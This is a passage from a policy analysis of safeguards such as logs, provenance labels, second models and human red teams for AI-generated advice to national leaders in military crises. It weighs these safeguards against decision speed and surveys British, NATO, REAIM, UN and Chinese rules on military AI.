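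The best time to train leaders themselves may be before they take office. An incoming US president has about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration, and could spend two hours of that time on the exercise with the future national security adviser and defence secretary. They would need to repeat it in office, because their staff will probably be using a different model by the time a crisis occurs.

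## Would safeguards cost a state its decision advantage?

Most safeguards would do little to reduce a state's decision advantage, because a safeguard slows a decision only if the leader has to wait for it. Software can write a log entry in under a second, and another model or a red team can work while staff are still drafting. Waiting matters most in a crisis that lasts a few hours, when staff have time to check the advice but an opponent can use that time to act.

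### The case against restrictions

Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that the side that can sense, decide and act fastest will win future wars, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *The Pentagon wants 'decision advantage.' Is that enough?* They have good reason to think people alone can't keep up. *Offset-X Evolved*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, points out that no group of people can absorb all the information available to it. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) expect AI to give earlier warning by detecting patterns that people miss. In the Taiwan example, a model could compare the brigade's fuel request with every similar request of the past ten years, which no analyst would have time to do.

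Refusing such a tool could lead to deaths. If a model had recognised the preparations for the attack of October 1973, for example, Israel could have called up its reserves sooner. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, made a related argument about targeting in *AI and Warfare*, predicting that AI would identify targets more accurately and reduce harm to civilians.

A rival may also refuse to slow down. Strategists in both the United States and China expect AI to enable better and faster decisions, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that China is using language models to evaluate threats while "declining to define the limits". The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* calls it "an invitation to disaster" to go without AI against opponents who operate at machine speed. That warning was about cyberattacks,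 drone swarms and missiles, but the same logic could apply to advice, because an opponent may act before a president has received any options.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI now shortens decisions from days to minutes. It recommends replacing the current American staff system, which dates back to Napoleon, with smaller, AI-enabled staffs. It still calls for human experts to verify the AI's recommendations.

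Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari led both the commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project, so the two bodies' views are not independent. The commission also saw dangers in the technology, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* indicates.

### How much time has AI saved?

The best measurements come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 in which military planners and AI tools worked on problems such as which aircraft should strike which targets.

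In the second experiment, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of Defense reported that the software was about as accurate as people, so the human plans presumably contained errors too.

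In the third experiment, reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

That comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

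Two tests by army officers more closely resemble the staff work behind an options paper. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the US Army's staff college. Fourteen students took about five hours to analyse a mission, or roughly 70 person-hours, while two students with AI took two hours, or four person-hours. The experimenters rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if they ignored slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The AI briefing also lacked a risk assessment, which a president would badly need in an options paper. The experimenters blamed this omission on gaps in the instructions.

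A brigade's staff at a training centre in Louisiana used AI to help write three full sets of orders in about 23 hours each. Three of its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, call this much faster than most brigades, but they had no comparison group. The AI invented names for map features and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught the errors because they checked everything. The officers devised the plans themselves and used AI mainly to extract tasks, write up the orders and suggest hard questions.

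*Media Monitor* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that AI made planning teams 36% faster with no loss of quality. It summarises coverage of an ebook by the AI company Scale AI and does not name the organisation that tested the teams.

AI has also sped up real operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces used it to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and don't show whether the targets were correctly identified.

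All these gains were in planning how to carry out a mission. No public test appears to have measured whether AI helps national leaders make faster or better decisions about whether to order one.

### Does a faster plan mean a faster decision?

Advocates often use "speed" to mean different things. When Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" in his January 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he was mainly discussing how quickly the military adopts new models. The DASH experiments measured how quickly staff draft plans. A government could be faster than its rivals at both and still take a day to decide whether to break a blockade.

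Suppose a decision on a naval escort takes six hours, including 19 minutes to draft the options. If AI cuts the drafting to one minute, the whole decision takes only 5% less time. Most of the remaining time goes to judging what China wants, consulting Taiwan and Japan, and deciding how much risk to accept.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, explain why this limit will probably persist. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, but both may be scarce in war. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* adds that there is little data on combat and that enemy deception can distort it.

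AI can slow leaders down. In the Taiwan exercise run by Chivvis and Kavanagh, the AI assistant gave the experts more material to weigh and authenticate. A fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest added to public pressure and also had to be verified. Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge that the United States could lose the initiative by delaying, but they think the delay could be worth accepting if it led leaders to consider more options.

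Some safeguards could shorten this delay. If staff already know how a model performed in realistic tests, they don't have to find out during a crisis. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calls the choice between safety and performance a "false dichotomy". That is largely true of testing, but less true of a red team, which takes time however good the model is.

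#### Time for diplomacy

Faster military decisions can also leave rival states less time to talk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that shorter decision times may increase errors and make hotline calls less useful. American staff might prepare a strike in ten minutes while officials in Beijing still need an hour to find out what their own brigade is doing.

The United Nations University adds that two fast systems could cause the attack each predicts if each treats the other side's defensive moves as confirmation. People can escalate in the same way without AI, but faster systems would leave them less time to notice it.

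Dennis Phua proposes four questions for leaders in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Before acting on an AI-enabled warning, they would ask whether the response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Under this approach, a government could keep much of the benefit of a fast warning by immediately waking its senior officials and pointing more satellites at the Chinese coast, but wait for confirmation before sending bombers to Guam.

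The best argument for AI is that it can give leaders more time to think. The brigade officers valued the hours they saved because their commander could use them to understand the problem. A government could use some of the saved time for safeguards. The three hours that AI saved at the staff college would be enough for a small red team to read the original reports. But leaders may feel pressure to use those hours to act sooner, especially if they believe their rival is doing the same.

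### Minutes, hours and days

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long these safeguards take in a crisis. The estimates below assume automatic logging and a red team already on duty. The estimate for the ban, which covers all AI advice, is based on the third DASH experiment and the staff college test.

| Safeguard | Missile warning, up to 30 minutes | Clash at sea, about six hours | Confrontation lasting days |
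|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None | None | None |
| Label | None, if software adds it | 5 minutes for a note on what people checked | 5 minutes per paper |
| Second model | 1 minute, with no time to settle a disagreement | 15 to 45 minutes if the models disagree | 1 to 2 hours if the models disagree |
| Human red team | Cannot finish in time | Up to 1 hour if it works alongside staff, 2 to 3 hours if it starts after them | Little if it works alongside staff, half a day if it starts after them |
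| Ban on AI advice | None, if planners wrote the options beforehand | 20 minutes to 3 hours | 3 hours or more per major paper |

Banning advice from language models reduces a state's decision advantage least when time is shortest, as during a missile warning. The president would choose among nuclear options that planners had written long before, so a model would have little drafting to speed up.

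The case for machine speed is much stronger in missile defence. Emil Michael of the Department of Defense gave Pirate Wires the example of a hypersonic barrage that leaves 90 seconds to respond and that people cannot stop unaided. None of the five safeguards would prevent an automated defence from firing, because it would not be advising anyone. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal on weapons from the US advocacy group ARI, calls for a human to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, but even it exempts urgent defence.

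Suppose a US destroyer escorting cargo ships to Taiwan exchanges fire with a Chinese frigate at 2 p.m., and the next convoy is due to sail at 8 p.m. The captain can defend the ship without waiting for a red team. The White House has to decide whether to send the convoy, strike back or call Beijing.

China could use an hour's delay to move more ships into the strait. The president's staff could limit the delay by starting the red team at 2 p.m. with the same raw reports and giving it until 5 p.m., finished or not. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 is based on the assumption that speed and safety can advance in parallel. That is realistic for a red team's first assessment, but nobody can check a paper's final wording until it is written. The last check should therefore be short and cover only the claims on which the use of force depends.

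President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. Several of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. In December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours.

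Waiting carried risk because Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites. But a red team that added half a day would have used only about a twelfth of the six days before the blockade announcement. Much of the value of those days came from argument among people who disagreed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a view that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in 1962 that officials avoided. This is speculation, and the article also says AI could make decisions more rational.

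### Can one state restrain itself alone?

A state benefits from a safeguard, whatever its rival does, when the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay it causes:

reduction in the chance of a serious error × harm from the error > chance that the delay matters × harm from the delay

Suppose a red-team review cuts the chance of acting on a false claim from 5% to 3%, but takes an hour, and that delay has a 1% chance of giving a rival a serious advantage. The review is worthwhile if the rival's advantage would be less than twice as bad as acting on the false claim. If the rival speeds up and the 1% becomes 4%, the review is worthwhile only if the advantage would be less than half as bad. The rival's speed can therefore determine whether a slow safeguard is worthwhile, but it makes almost no difference to a log, which causes no delay.

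Checking the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo would clearly have been worth an hour's delay. A cargo ship covers about 15 nautical miles in that time, so US forces could still have caught it. Boarding it because of the report could have started a fight with China.

Testing models and training staff also help a state whatever its rival does, because the work happens before the crisis. Both cost money and delay new models. Being a few months behind might matter in a cyberwar, but it is unlikely to determine whether a president understands a blockade.

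Some states may see an advantage in removing people from decisions. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats are more credible when automated systems back them, because leaders are less able to change their minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But an opponent facing a more credible threat also has more to fear from a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. A state can therefore gain by keeping people in charge and convincing its rival that it has done so.

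Pressure to drop safeguards can also come from a state's own government. Hegseth's memo ordered officials to track how fast they deploy AI, and to review the funding of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise for a human-only red team could easily face such a review. If officials measure only speed, safeguards will look like a loss. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends measuring the quality of decisions and how well leaders can control escalation.

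Mutual restraint is most useful when it would be dangerous for only one side to wait. After the clash at sea, neither government may want to hold its ships back while the other brings in more. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, suggests confidence-building measures, such as states sharing information and notifying each other about AI-enabled systems, because every country wants to avoid an accidental war. The two governments could also agree in advance to answer the hotline and keep reinforcements out of the area for two hours after any exchange of fire. Each could see whether the other's ships had moved, even though it could not verify whether the other was using AI advice.

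## What have other governments and international bodies adopted?

Britain has the firmest published rules outside the United States, because they bind its defence staff. Several international texts cover AI that advises people as well as AI in weapons, but all are voluntary, and the United States has not endorsed the latest one. Half of the main texts include training, and fewer include record-keeping. None appears to require a second model or a red team that works without AI.

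### Britain's rules for defence staff

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal directive. The ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow it, but the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive requires AI to comply with the law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

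Britain's JSP 936 covers models that only give advice, which the US directive on autonomous weapons does not. *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that it covers digital systems as well as robots. JSP 936 would apply if a British headquarters asked a model for ways to respond to the blockade of Taiwan.

Of the five safeguards, training is the one JSP 936 comes closest to adopting. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics, explains that staff involved with AI systems must be suitably qualified and understand how the systems behave and what their limits are. This requirement probably doesn't cover a minister who only reads a paper produced with such a system.

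There is some evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence has carried out the directive. Each of its major organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The article summarises *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's own account of its progress. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, and *Supporting Resources* tells readers to ask a defence contact for it. Outsiders therefore can't check what an assessor would ask about a model that drafts options.

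The directive also doesn't cover some officials close to the prime minister. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee and the staff of its National Security Council work in the Cabinet Office, outside the defence ministry, so an official there could use a model to condense a defence paper into one page without breaching JSP 936. The 2024 US memorandum had a similar gap around the White House.

Cabinet Office staff have the UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025), which advises civil servants to learn AI's limitations and keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is not legally binding. It also advises departments to tell the public when a chatbot has written a reply, but nothing equivalent appears to cover briefings for ministers. The questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, put to ChatGPT became public under freedom of information law, not under a rule on AI.

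The European Union has much stronger AI laws in general, but its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The Swedish prime minister's second opinions

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used AI for a second opinion. According to iAfrica, he consulted ChatGPT and LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite".

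Simone Fischer-Hübner, a cybersecurity researcher at Karlstad University, warned that "you have to be very careful" with tools such as ChatGPT. According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, Kristersson's spokesperson replied that Kristersson did not use sensitive information.

Using only public information addresses the worry about leaks, but a model's answers can still influence a leader's decisions. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could make a leader overconfident in it. Research on automation bias offers some support for her warning.

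Kristersson described two sensible practices: asking for the opposite view, which is better than asking for reasons to support a decision, and using products from two developers. But the reports do not show that he asked both products the same question. A model told to argue the other side is also an assigned devil's advocate, and Nemeth found assigned devil's advocates less useful than sincere dissenters.

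Sweden does not appear to have adopted a rule on how a prime minister may use chatbots in response to Kristersson's use of them, and there is no sign that he used one in a crisis decision. The case shows that a head of government can start consulting models without a formal programme, while most rules cover only the systems that agencies buy. His office could have partly addressed this gap by keeping the exchanges and telling his advisers when an exchange had influenced him.

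### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO's members adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy commits them to six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. The principles apply to military AI in general, including systems that give advice. They are a political commitment, and each ally chooses how to meet them. For example, an ally could take "traceability" to require a full log of prompts and answers, or only a file on how the developer built the system.

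NATO also needs to decide on safeguards for its own headquarters. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command, partly to speed up planning and decisions.

The US-led Political Declaration on military AI is more specific. The United States launched it in February 2023 and released a revised version that November, by which time 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that the declaration is not a binding treaty.

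The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* covers decision support systems that help defence leaders "at all levels" as well as weapons, according to the trade publication Defense and Munitions. The text, which AGORA reproduces, says states should provide training, partly to reduce automation bias. It also calls for documentation that defence personnel can audit. The documentation provision concerns how developers build a system, so a state could comply without storing the system's outputs during a crisis.

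### The REAIM summits

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. Its documents have become more detailed while support for them has fallen.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 states |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 states |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 states on the day, 45 on Spain's later list |

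The United States endorsed the Seoul document, according to The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Britain, France and Pakistan, three of the nine nuclear-armed states, among its endorsers.

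REAIM (2026) is the most useful international text on AI advice. It states that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on people's training and fatigue. Fatigue is a realistic concern for crisis staff working a second night without sleep, but the text contains no recommendations for dealing with it.

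Several of its recommendations would help in the Taiwan example:

- States should train both the operators of military AI and the people in the chain of command, including a period of familiarisation before operational use. A headquarters that followed this advice would not introduce a new model halfway through a blockade.
- They should link each system to the uses for which someone has tested it. If staff had tested a model only on summaries, asking it for military options would be a new use.
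- They should keep audit trails and report incidents, and consider digital forensics and after-action reviews. Investigators could then study a near miss such as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo, provided that the trail included the chatbot's answers.

Taken literally, the chain of command could include national leaders. France endorsed the text, and its president heads the armed forces, so the recommendation arguably covers the president too. There is no public sign that any government interprets it this way.

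The document has little force because it only "invites" states, companies and others to act "as applicable", and nobody checks whether they do. RSIS (2026) adds that the document leaves out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, and that there may not be another summit. The document also omits nuclear weapons, although the Seoul document had called for human control of decisions about their use.

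### United Nations resolutions

The UN General Assembly first adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, with American support. A year later the United States voted against the next version, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare reported that the US delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of military AI. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations.

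General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The main practical result of the 2025 text was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on the subject, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed systems that recommend courses of action to commanders, and that many warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed on none, and Russia opposed anything binding.

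On 30 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Uyen Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The dialogue might eventually produce shared rules on AI advice, but it does not require governments to change what their staff do now.

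Talks on weapons have gone further. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Many had wanted a binding ban. Even a strong instrument would probably not apply to a language model that persuades a president to order an attack with conventional weapons.

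Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It does not directly address government use either. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. An alert could help crisis staff if it revealed a fault in the model they use. But the promises have no deadlines, and they concern the safety of AI systems more than how officials rely on them.

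### What is known about China

No published Chinese rule appears to govern what a language model may output to a commander or a member of the leadership. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public, not models that military staff use internally. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks on weapons, China called for human responsibility in military AI, but the paper does not bind Chinese officers.

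China's record on voluntary texts is mixed. It endorsed the first REAIM document but not the second or third. It did not vote against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI or abstain.

China has published no rule on how its officers may use models, but it may well have secret orders on the subject. The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, which gives it a strong reason to restrict any system that might displace its own judgment. Other governments can't verify whether such restrictions exist, so an American official who receives an unexpected message from Beijing during a crisis can't tell whether a model helped to write it or to interpret the American message before it.

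### Which of the five safeguards appear

| Text | Force | Covers AI advice? | Safeguards it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Binds British defence staff | Yes | Training |
| *AI Playbook* | Guidance for British civil servants | Yes | Training; labels on chatbot replies to the public |
| NATO strategy | Political commitment | Yes | Traceability, which could include logs |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Training; auditable documentation |
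| REAIM, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, as part of military AI | Human control of nuclear decisions, but no ban on advice |
| REAIM, 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, by name | Training; audit trails |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Non-binding | Yes, as part of military AI | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Not directly | None |

Training is probably the most common safeguard because it is easy to promise and states can carry it out without revealing anything. Audit trails are less common, and none of these texts clearly requires a provenance label on papers for a national leader. The closest provision is the *AI Playbook*'s advice on chatbot replies, which protects citizens asking about matters such as tax bills but does not cover papers a prime minister reads in a crisis.

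None of these texts includes model diversity or human-only red teams. Most of them regulate one AI system at a time, by setting out who tests it, who operates it and who is accountable for the result. These two safeguards concern how an office organises its advice, so they fit poorly into such rules. British defence staff have a *Red Teaming Handbook*, but its third edition came out in 2021, before language models were in common use, so it gave teams no reason to work without them.
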